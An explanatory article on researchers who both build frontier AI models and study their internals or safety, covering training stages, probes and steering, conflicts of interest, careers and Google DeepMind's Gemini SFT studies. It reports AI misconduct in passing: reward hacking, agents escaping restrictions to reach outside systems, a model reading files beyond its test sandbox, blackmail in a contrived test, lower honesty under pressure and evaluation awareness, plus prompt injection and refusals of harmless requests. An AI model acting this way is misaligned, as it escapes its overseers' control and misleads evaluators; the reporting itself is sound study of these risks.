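# People who both build frontier AI models and do interpretability or safety research

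## How frontier models are trained and studied, and what a dual role is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all train frontier models and employ researchers who study how the models work inside or try to keep them from causing harm. The builders and the researchers are often the same people or answer to the same manager. People have a dual role if they both build frontier models and research their inner workings or safety, if they direct both kinds of work, or if they do one kind while others at the same company do the other.

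People who train a model can examine it closely and act on what they find, but the arrangement also leaves companies judging their own products. How much weight this advantage and this drawback deserve depends on how companies train the models and what researchers can learn by looking inside them.

### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers design a training process that adjusts the weights, rather than writing them by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers don't need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do.

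Anthropic and OpenAI describe the training of their newest models only in outline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller model whose training is easier to follow. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that built it, published everything, including the data, the code and every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one point in its training). Olmo 3 is not a frontier model, but it went through the same broad stages.

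Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Engineers cut an enormous collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. The training software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took nine and a half days on 512 specialised chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, one on text rich in mathematics and code and one on long documents. Larger companies work at a larger scale. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*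 (2026) reports pretraining that began with 30 trillion tokens and about 8,000 newer chips.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. At Anthropic, a Pretraining team handles this stage and develops the next generation of models, according to the company's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pre-training*. A group called ML Performance and Scaling trains the production versions, according to Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*.

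Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo's took about nine days, partly because the team had to find good settings by trial and error. It began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many of the examples contained long reasoning, so the model learned to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before its answer. Ettinger and colleagues then trained it on pairs of answers, one better than the other, so that it learned to favour the better kind.

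Reinforcement learning (RL) came last. In RL the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, the grader can be a program that checks the result. For open conversation, it is often a second model trained on human rankings. The team produced the first reasoning version of the 32-billion-weight Olmo with five days of RL, and later ran RL for another 21 days to get a better one. The 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of that first version would have cost about $2.75 million at market rates for the chips.

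Post-training recipes change fast. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* traces a shift from using a single pipeline in 2022 to training and merging several specialist models in 2026. Microsoft AI took a similar approach, with one specialist for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety together. In all of these recipes, somebody has to write the grader, and lecture slides from UT Austin describe the reward as "a design decision". A poorly designed grader can lead to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task. Anthropic has a Post-Training team for this stage, and its *Join our team* page has listed separate openings for reinforcement learning engineers.

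Testing starts before training ends. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers save snapshots of the model during training and keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. The company's Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, while its Alignment team studies the risks they pose. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside groups, including the evaluator METR, tested some versions, and their results fed into the launch decision. Anthropic then released the same weights as Fable 5.1, which is available to everyone and has extra safeguards around biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1, which is for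 vetted organisations and has some of those safeguards relaxed.

OpenAI has moved part of the testing earlier still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) requires a new model of that class to get through alignment evaluations before the company's staff can use it widely. Alignment here means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend.

### Looking inside

Testing shows what a model does, while interpretability research studies what happens inside it. Researchers in "mechanistic" interpretability try to work out the algorithms in a model's weights. Anthropic says its interpretability team is trying to reverse engineer trained networks, which it compares to binary computer programs. The algorithms can be ones that no programmer would have chosen. For example, Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier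 transforms, a method researchers understood only in retrospect.

Researchers can study a network by taking it apart and asking what each piece does, or by starting from a human concept and looking for where the network represents it. The second approach is easier to illustrate.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many concepts correspond roughly to a direction. A common way to find a concept's direction is to average the activations on examples where the concept is present, then subtract the average on examples of something else. *Line of Sight* (2025) applies this method to models that take images.

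In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of such directions for emotions in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice, and the researchers vary only the dose. As the dose rises towards a life-threatening amount, activity along the "afraid" direction rises and activity along "calm" falls. Both changes can be measured just before Claude starts to answer. Because only the dose changes, the "afraid" direction cannot simply be responding to frightening words, though this does not show that Claude feels fear. *Gemotions*, an outside replication on an open model from Google, used 171,000 stories covering 171 emotions.

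A probe is a small classifier that reads a direction like this one automatically. The researcher leaves the model's weights alone, collects activations from examples with known labels, and trains a simple predictor on them, as in *RAPTOR* (2026). In its usual form the predictor computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. With other labels, the same method could give a probe for deception or for requests about weapons.

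*Line of Sight* warns that a probe can find information that is present in a model's activations but does not affect what the model does. Researchers check for this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. They replace the activations h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and see whether the output changes. The emotion study passed this kind of test. Annaswamy, in an essay on the paper, reports that amplifying the "desperate" direction sharply increased reward hacking, while weakening it and adding calm led the model to accept failure.

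Steering also has limits. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the effect of steering follows an S-shaped curve as the strength of the push, α, increases. The curve is nearly straight for small values of α and then flattens. Some concepts are also not single directions. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the example of the days of the week, which models can represent as a circle.

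### Capabilities work and safety research

Capabilities work aims to make models able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes alignment, evaluation and much interpretability work. Both are defined by their aims, which are clear in cases at either extreme. Microsoft AI's engineers were doing capabilities work when they calculated how much more training an old design would need to match a new one. Anthropic's testers were doing safety research when they checked whether Mythos 5.1 could help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

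Much of the work on frontier models is both product development and safety research, mostly because an assistant that does what its developers intend is also a better product. For example, in a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, against 96.23% for an earlier model. That resistance protects users, and it also means a business might trust the agent with its email. This work happens during training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment changes that extend from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. At Microsoft AI, the two goals conflicted, and engineers had to balance safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, with helpfulness training, which teaches it to comply, in one process.

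Interpretability research can also serve both safety and capabilities. The goals Sharkey and colleagues list for the field include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous thinking and improving how models train and run. A researcher sincerely pursuing the first goal can produce results that help a colleague with the second.

### Three forms of dual role

The most direct form of dual role is doing both capabilities work and safety research. In July, Anthropic (2026) advertised for a research engineer on its Post-Training team, which trains base models further to improve their "capabilities, alignment, and safety". Whoever took that job would do both in the same week, perhaps in the same experiment.

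A person directs both kinds of work if they set the priorities, budgets and timetables for each, whether or not they run experiments. Chief executives are the clearest case. Dario Amodei, for example, heads Anthropic, which has both a Pretraining team and an Interpretability team.

In the loosest form of dual role, model builders and safety researchers share an employer. Members of Anthropic's Interpretability team may never work on a pretraining run, but the team's stated purpose is to make it possible to trust "the models we build". Google has a similar arrangement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes work with a separate group at the company, the Gemini Introspection workstream, which added probes to the Gemini models that customers use. OpenAI's safety overview covers both training and safety work but doesn't name the teams responsible.

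Different forms of dual role put different pressures on people. An engineer who both builds models and does interpretability or safety research knows exactly how much delay an awkward finding would cause. An interpretability researcher at the same company may not know this, but is paid out of the same revenue.

### Conflicts of interest, and the judgements they touch

A person has a conflict of interest when they ought to make a judgement on certain grounds but also have another interest that could sway it, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company before the court has a conflict even if the ruling is fair. Pointing out a conflict is therefore not an accusation. A record of honest decisions does not remove the conflict, though it is good evidence of how much damage the conflict has done.

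Money is the most visible second interest at AI companies. Anthropic advertised the pretraining scaling job at $315,000 to $560,000 a year plus equity, whose value depends on how well the company's models sell. Loyalty to colleagues is another interest, as is the belief that the world is better off if one's own company stays ahead. That belief may be the hardest interest to notice because it feels like a principle. Some interests encourage alarm, since a safety researcher can build a reputation by finding something frightening.

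The first of the three judgements at stake is what to study. A company with a limited number of researchers might choose between building a probe that catches misuse of a product already on sale and investigating whether the next model's training has gone wrong. Both are safety research, but only the investigation could prevent a launch. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from mapping mechanisms towards applying its methods to real models. There are good scientific reasons for this shift, but an outsider who sees only the choice cannot tell whether anything else influenced it.

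Companies then decide which findings to report, and readers of a system card cannot tell how many were left out. To their credit, the companies do publish unflattering results. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and six days after publication it expanded its account of the limitations of its alignment tests. But the companies also decide how serious each finding is. When an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment, Anthropic itself rated the incident low in severity.

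The last judgement is whether to train or release a model at all. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents got around their restrictions and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in response, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In September it released Astra, which had not been involved in the incident, after deciding that its new safeguards were sufficient. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability under the company's own safety framework. At Anthropic, such decisions go for approval to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is a company employee.

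## The people who have done both

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI built a language model and examined its internals in the same project. Two of them later worked on GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. Several other members of the GPT-3 team left to found Anthropic, where some now run frontier model training. Papers in this field often list who did what, so readers can check how many people did both kinds of work.

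### A single unit for sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever wanted to know whether a model trained only to predict text would pick up something about its meaning. Their model read text one byte at a time (in English, roughly one character) and predicted the next byte. It was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformers that companies use today, and it kept a running summary of the text so far in 4,096 numbers called units. They trained it on 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took about a month on four graphics chips.

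The researchers then tested whether that summary could distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They trained a probe on the 4,096 units, with a penalty that pushed it to use as few of them as possible, and found that one unit stood out. A rule that checked only whether this unit's value was above a threshold classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe that used all 4,096 units. Almost all the information about sentiment that the model kept was in that one unit, although nobody had labelled the Amazon reviews as good or bad during training.

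In an early version of steering, they also fixed the unit's value while the model generated reviews. At +1 the reviews were favourable, and at −1 they were mostly complaints, though some still contained a kind sentence.

The result was below the best IMDB score at the time, which was 94.09%. On Yelp reviews, which are about businesses rather than products, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. The experiment showed where the information was in the network, but not how the network computed it.

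The paper is hard to classify as either capabilities work or interpretability. Its headline result was a record 91.8% on a standard sentiment benchmark, compared with 90.2% for a combination of 30 earlier models. Radford and his colleagues found the unit while trying to explain why their model did so well with so few labelled examples. Safety does not seem to have been a motive.

### The same names on three papers

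In January 2020 ten researchers published the paper that gave the industry its main planning tool. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large number of models, the biggest with 1.5 billion weights, and measured how the prediction penalty (−log p, averaged over the text) fell as the models grew. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the results fitted a simple formula:

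L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the average penalty, N is the number of weights and N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the penalty by about 0.95, and making the model a hundred times larger multiplies it by about 0.70. These gains are modest for the money, but they were predictable, so a company could decide how large a model to train before paying for it.

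According to the paper's contribution note, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford wrote the transformer code. Radford also worked on the datasets with Jeff Wu and Benjamin Chess, and Dario Amodei gave guidance throughout.

Four months later all ten co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), with 21 others. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times more than any earlier model of its kind. Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and they used the scaling laws to guide the size of the model and its dataset. Amodei designed and led the research. The paper's best-known finding was in-context learning, the model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its weights.

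Most of the work on the GPT-3 list was engineering, but some of the people listed did work closer to safety research. Ariel Herbert-Voss analysed how malicious users might exploit the model, Jack Clark led the analysis of its ethical impacts, and Amanda Askell and Girish Sastry ran the tests with human judges.

The third paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, came from Anthropic in December 2021. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues tried to reverse engineer very small transformers. Their models had at most two layers, against GPT-3's 96, and left out the parts of each layer that are hardest to interpret. In the two-layer models they found components they called induction heads. Roughly, an induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Elhage and colleagues argued that these heads could explain in-context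 learning in such small models.

The GPT-3 team had made that ability famous. Kaplan and McCandlish had worked on GPT-3, measuring how in-context learning improved with model size, and nineteen months later they co-wrote a paper on the mechanism behind it. Eight of the 25 people who wrote the circuits paper had also worked on GPT-3 (Dario Amodei, Askell, Brown, Clark, Tom Henighan, Kaplan, Ben Mann and McCandlish), and five of those eight had worked on the scaling laws. Six of Anthropic's seven co-founders are among the 25. The seventh, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president.

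Counting names overstates the overlap, though. Chris Olah led the project, drafted the article and discovered induction heads. The ideas grew out of about a year of work by Olah, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda, none of whom is an author of the scaling-laws or GPT-3 papers. Most of the GPT-3 veterans worked on Anthropic's training infrastructure instead. Brown, McCandlish and Kaplan led that work, with Nicholas Joseph, Henighan and Mann as core contributors. Elhage and colleagues credited it because, they wrote, access to models, including large ones, made all of their interpretability research possible. So most of the eight shared authors had gone from building GPT-3 to building the models that Olah's group studied.

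Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei are among the colleagues credited with especially important insights into the theory, and Amodei also helped frame the argument. Brown and McCandlish helped Elhage write Garcon, a software library that lets researchers read the activations of a model of any size. Elhage is the clearest example of someone who has done both kinds of work, and is the only listed author marked as a core contributor to both the research and the infrastructure.

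### Scaling laws for an interpretability tool

At OpenAI, people who had built GPT models also took part in interpretability research. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem that the sentiment result had made look easier than it is. Most units in a large model respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one by one is not much use. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few simpler features, chosen from a very long list.

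The version in the paper works in two steps. The autoencoder first takes the activations x and computes a score for every feature on its list, then keeps only the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few scores that survive:

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂. Since only k features can be active at once, training pushes each one to represent something specific. Gabriel Goh suggested the TopK rule. Earlier methods limited activity with a penalty that also shrank the useful scores.

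The team trained its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text. In large autoencoders, many features tend to stop activating altogether. Without countermeasures, this happened to up to 90% of features in the team's tests. With two fixes, it happened to 7% of features in the largest autoencoder.

Much of the paper applies the methods of Kaplan and colleagues to this new tool. Gao's team measured how the reconstruction error fell as the number of features, the number active at once and the computing power increased, and found power laws again. Radford suggested one of the terms in the fitted formula. The team also tested how well a probe that read a single feature could detect each of 61 concepts for which it had labelled data. Radford advised on that test too, which resembles the one that had picked out the sentiment unit seven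 years earlier.

The researchers were frank about how much the autoencoder missed. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the measure used in earlier papers. The researchers preferred the less flattering compute comparison because the older measure is high even for poor reconstructions.

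Three of the nine authors, Radford, Wu and Ilya Sutskever, had worked on GPT-3. Wu, who had helped to build the datasets for the scaling-laws paper, managed the core researchers and studied how the output changed when the team switched off individual features. Radford advised. Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which included the interpretability group. Leo Gao wrote the training code and ran most of the experiments. Gao had earlier been the first author of The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text that the volunteer group EleutherAI released openly at the end of 2020, so Gao too had worked on data for capabilities research, but outside the large companies.

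| Paper | Authors | Also authors of the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues, sentiment unit (2017) | 3 | 2 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, scaling laws (2020) | 10 | 10 |
| Elhage and colleagues, transformer circuits (2021) | 25 | 8 |
| Gao and colleagues, sparse autoencoders (2024) | 9 | 3 |

Only Radford is an author of all four OpenAI papers. The sparse autoencoder paper and the circuits paper share no authors, so by 2024 the two companies had separate interpretability groups, each alongside people who had worked on GPT-3.

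### Careers at Anthropic

Dario Amodei did both kinds of work before Anthropic existed. He trained as a biophysicist, worked at Google and joined OpenAI in 2016, where he ran both the safety team and a team that studied scaling laws, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*. He rose to vice president of research, left in December 2020 after disagreements over how AI should be built, and set up Anthropic with colleagues the following month. He was still its chief executive in November 2026.

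Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, joined the Johns Hopkins University faculty in 2012 and worked on the scaling laws as a consultant to OpenAI. At Anthropic he helped develop constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges its own answers against written principles and learns from those judgements. According to Observer, in 2025 he oversaw the development of Anthropic's models and the head of alignment science reported to him. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) said he was also the Responsible Scaling Officer in April 2026. *Anthropic eyes historic listing* (Business Today, November 2026) gives his title as chief science officer.

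McCandlish, also a physicist by training, built and led the OpenAI team that studied how models improve with scale. He was Anthropic's chief technology officer until October 2025 and has since been its chief architect. Business Today describes that job as overseeing large-scale training and the infrastructure behind it, so he now mainly builds models. His interpretability work seems to have been mostly the tools, training systems and ideas he contributed in 2021.

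Nicholas Joseph went from safety to capabilities. He was on OpenAI's safety team before he joined Anthropic, where he had become a core contributor to the training infrastructure by the end of 2021. In May 2026 he was head of pretraining, according to TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*. That month he welcomed Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, to the team. Karpathy was to lead work on using Claude to speed up pretraining research.

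Leike has continued to work on safety. After leaving OpenAI, he joined Anthropic in 2024 as alignment science lead, and Observer still listed him in that post in April 2026. His title at the end of 2026 is less certain, because in September CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* used that title for a colleague, Evan Hubinger.

But Anthropic's alignment researchers also work on the product. According to the team's page, *Alignment*, they develop methods, environments and datasets for training Claude, and they test whether the models stay honest and harmless. Askell, for example, ran human evaluations for GPT-3, is an author of the circuits paper, and now leads the team that shapes Claude's character, as described in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (October 2026). Askell is also the main author of Claude's "constitution", the document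 that sets out how Claude should behave.

Olah is the most specialised researcher among Anthropic's founders. He spent three years at Google Brain, Google's former AI research group, then joined OpenAI in 2018 and led interpretability research there. He went on to co-found Anthropic, and in late 2026 he was still leading its research into how models work, although the company's share-sale documents list him only as a "member of the technical staff", according to Mint. He has not led the training of a frontier model, but he helped write the principles for Claude's behaviour.

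### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

After Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Jakub Pachocki became chief scientist. He had joined the company in 2017 and led the development of GPT-4. He still held the post in September 2026, when CBS News quoted his warning that the present moment "calls for extreme caution", partly because it is getting harder to know how capable the models are. Because a chief scientist is responsible for research in general, Pachocki probably has some authority over safety research as well as capabilities work, though it is hard to judge how much from outside. Gao and Wu were both at OpenAI when the sparse autoencoder paper came out in June 2024, but that was too long ago to show what their roles are now.

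At Google DeepMind, roles are a better guide than author lists to who has done both kinds of work. The reports on its Gemini models list well over a thousand people, so an interpretability researcher's name among them is very weak evidence that they helped build the models.

Nanda, one of the core researchers on the circuits paper, says in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that he no longer works at Anthropic. He went on to lead mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind. In 2024 Rohin Shah led the alignment research there, which included Nanda's team, and Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, headed the wider AI safety and alignment organisation. Her organisation was also responsible for the safety training of the current Gemini models. Safety training is part of post-training, so Dragan was directing both research on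 future risks and part of the work on a commercial product. Shah and Nanda were mainly researchers whose employer also built frontier models. These roles may have changed since 2024.

### Who fits which form

The three forms of dual role describe a person's job at a particular time, so the table gives each person's latest role and its date.

| Person | Work on building models | Work on safety or interpretability | Latest role | Form |
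|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Led GPT-3 research | Ran OpenAI's safety team | Chief executive, Anthropic (November 2026) | Directs both |
| Jared Kaplan | Co-led scaling laws | Constitutional AI | Chief science officer, Anthropic (November 2026) | Directs both |
| Jakub Pachocki | Led GPT-4 development | Public warnings; formal authority unclear | Chief scientist, OpenAI (September 2026) | Probably directs both |
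| Anca Dragan | Safety training of Gemini | Headed safety and alignment | Same post, Google DeepMind (2024) | Directs both, in part |
| Sam McCandlish | Co-led scaling laws; oversees training | Tools and ideas for circuits research | Chief architect, Anthropic (November 2026) | Shares an employer; did some of both in 2021 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Training infrastructure; pretraining | OpenAI's safety team | Head of pretraining, Anthropic (May 2026) | Shares an employer |
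| Jan Leike | His field includes training methods for Claude | Co-led Superalignment | Alignment science lead, Anthropic (April 2026) | Between doing both and sharing an employer |
| Leo Gao | The Pile, an open training dataset | Sparse autoencoders | Researcher, OpenAI (June 2024) | Shares an employer |
| Rohin Shah | None prominent | Led alignment research | Same post, Google DeepMind (2024) | Shares an employer |
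| Neel Nanda | None prominent | Circuits research | Interpretability lead, Google DeepMind (2024) | Shares an employer |
| Chris Olah | None prominent | Leads interpretability | Co-founder and researcher, Anthropic (November 2026) | Poor fit |

None of the eleven is a clear example of doing both at once. The people who come closest are less senior, such as Elhage in 2021 or the members of Anthropic's alignment team who write training data and also run tests. This is partly because people tend to move to one side or into managing both as they become more senior. It may also partly reflect who gets written about, since newspapers profile executives, while contribution notes are the main public record of everyone else's work.

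Joseph's case shows a weakness in the scheme. Judged by his present job, he is a builder who shares an employer with safety researchers, and someone who had only ever worked on pretraining would get the same label. But Joseph also knows from experience how a safety team works. That experience may well help him understand a safety concern when somebody raises one, but it isn't necessarily a safeguard, because it doesn't change the incentives of his current job.

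Olah is the hardest to categorize. His daily work places him with Nanda and Shah, as a researcher whose employer also trains frontier models. But unlike them, he co-founded the company that trains the models he studies. He is also one of its largest individual shareholders.

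## What researchers inside the companies can see that outsiders cannot

The main argument for letting the people who build frontier models also study them is that they have more access than outsiders. Customers use a commercial model through an interface that takes and returns text. Researchers at the company can also examine unreleased versions of the model, search its training data and read its activations as it runs. This access has been decisive for questions about particular commercial models, such as where Gemini's habits come from. It has mattered much less for questions about how language models work in general, which outsiders can study using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

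### What insiders have

Researchers inside the companies can work out when a behaviour appeared by running the same task on unreleased checkpoints from before and after each training stage. An outsider who sees a finished model cheat on a coding task can only guess whether it learned to do so in pretraining, SFT or RL. Contact with the people who train the model probably helps too, and Anthropic's interpretability team has done joint work with the company's pretraining team.

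The exact training mixture, meaning which examples went into a training stage and in what proportions, can show where a behaviour came from. Researchers who have it can change some of the examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. Outsiders can do this with Olmo 3, whose makers published all its data, but companies don't publish the mixtures for their commercial models.

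User logs record what people really ask. Prompts that researchers write often look like tests, and models notice this. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Claude models that Anthropic released in November 2026 suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Real prompts mostly avoid this problem, but users' privacy is a good reason not to share them with outsiders.

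Some interpretability tools, such as OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, are themselves large models, so training them takes a lot of computing power. According to an Anthropic job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, the work "looks a lot like model pretraining" and involves keeping training jobs stable across thousands of chips. The advertised projects included a pipeline to collect and shuffle petabytes of activations.

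The same advertisement describes special software for running models. It lets researchers change a model's activations partway through a computation, for example by adding a steering vector. Paying customers can't do this to Claude, though anyone with enough hardware can do it to an open-weight model.

### Gemini without its reinforcement learning

In mid-2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team used three of these kinds of access in one experiment to find out which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-relevant behaviour. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes the work. The team took the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and put them through SFT with Gemini's own mixture, but no RL. They then compared the resulting models with the production versions on five sets of tests.

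| Test set | What the model faced | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| ODCV, a published benchmark | Tasks with a target to hit and rules to respect | Breaking the rules to hit the target |
| Alignment dilemmas, adapted from the auditing tool Petri | A single prompt that poses a dilemma | Wrong choices, and signs that the model recognised a test |
| Safety prompts | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful | Unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones |
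| Reward hacking task | An algorithm to speed up, with a timing script that the model may not edit | Share of attempts in which the model cheated |
| User prompts | 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from the free tier of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models | Unwanted behaviour in the model's reasoning and answers |

The SFT-only models and the production models were "remarkably similar" on all the tests. The team had expected them to differ. It concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and that SFT is a good place to intervene. An outsider could have run the published tests on the production models, but would have had no SFT-only Gemini to compare them with.

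The researchers did not extend the result to other companies' models, and they warned that it might not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also expected many of the hits among the user prompts to be false alarms, because other models did the grading. The study's title slightly overstates what the experiment showed. To separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, the team would also have needed to show results for the pretraining-only models, which one reader asked for.

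Another reader suggested more bluntly that Google's post-training team might simply be "bad at safety RL". If so, the study is mostly evidence about how one company does RL, rather than about RL in general. The reader thought Gemini resembled Sydney, the erratic chatbot Microsoft put into Bing in 2023, more than Claude and GPT models did. That comparison is shaky because commenters could not agree on whether Sydney had gone through any RL. The reader also suggested that RL might change properties these tests don't detect.

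The published results aren't enough to tell whether Google's safety RL is unusually weak. Anthropic and OpenAI could help answer that by running the same experiment on their own models. Nobody outside Google can repeat the original experiment, because that would require the base models, the SFT mixture and the logs. Readers therefore have to trust the team, though its decision to publish something awkward for colleagues who work on Gemini's RL counts in its favour.

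### Why deleting the bad examples often failed

In a follow-up that June, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, the Google DeepMind team reported that deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted habit is often a surprisingly poor way to stop the model from learning it. The researchers studied three habits that Gemini has after SFT. It expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is really 2026, and resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

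The team replaced the answers in the training data rather than deleting examples. It took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's public SFT data and gathered four sets of answers: the ones Olmo had been trained on, and new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. It then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set. Because the prompts stayed the same, any difference between the resulting models had to come from the answers.

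The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Flash learned from Gemini's answers, but not when it learned from Olmo's. With answers from Kimi or GLM, Flash's scores moved toward those models' own scores. This suggests that much of the problem came from the teacher, the model that writes the example answers. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

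The team then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts made Flash doubt the date, and using Olmo's answers for only those prompts stopped it. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. Blackmail also rose when the team used Gemini's answers for 89 prompts from one safety dataset, less than 1% of the total.

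A plausible reading is that when developers delete the bad examples, the model falls back on similar examples that remain, and that it needs a good example in their place. The researchers started with seven hypotheses and could rule out only some of them. The evidence went against one, "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data. That effect depends on the two models starting from the same initial weights, and Flash and Pro did not. The team still could not say which features of the data let a habit survive filtering. The blackmail comparison has a further weakness, since Olmo may refrain only because it rarely notices the opportunity.

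The follow-up also changes how to read the first study, because RL may still shape Gemini's safety through the teacher model. If the teacher was itself trained with RL, habits it learned there can reach the next model through SFT. The team noted that this can be useful, since developers can instil a good behaviour in one teacher with RL and then pass it on more easily.

Researchers outside the companies could have done much of this second experiment. The prompts and three of the four sets of answers came from public data or open-weight models, and a university group could run a similar comparison on an open base model. But that group could not find out why Gemini in particular expresses doubt about the date.

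### Audits before release

Anthropic also uses interpretability to examine models before releasing them. It has advertised for engineers who can help bring the research into safety audits "with real deadlines". One measurement in the system card it published for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows what such an audit can add.

In an automated audit, evaluators put a model through many simulated situations and check how it behaves. The results can mislead if the model recognises the simulation and behaves differently as a result. Sometimes the model writes down its suspicion, and anyone with the transcript can read it, but sometimes the only trace is in its activations.

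cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, sets out Anthropic's procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence of test awareness is weak, or that the awareness has no connection to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means that the readings from inside the model link the awareness to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

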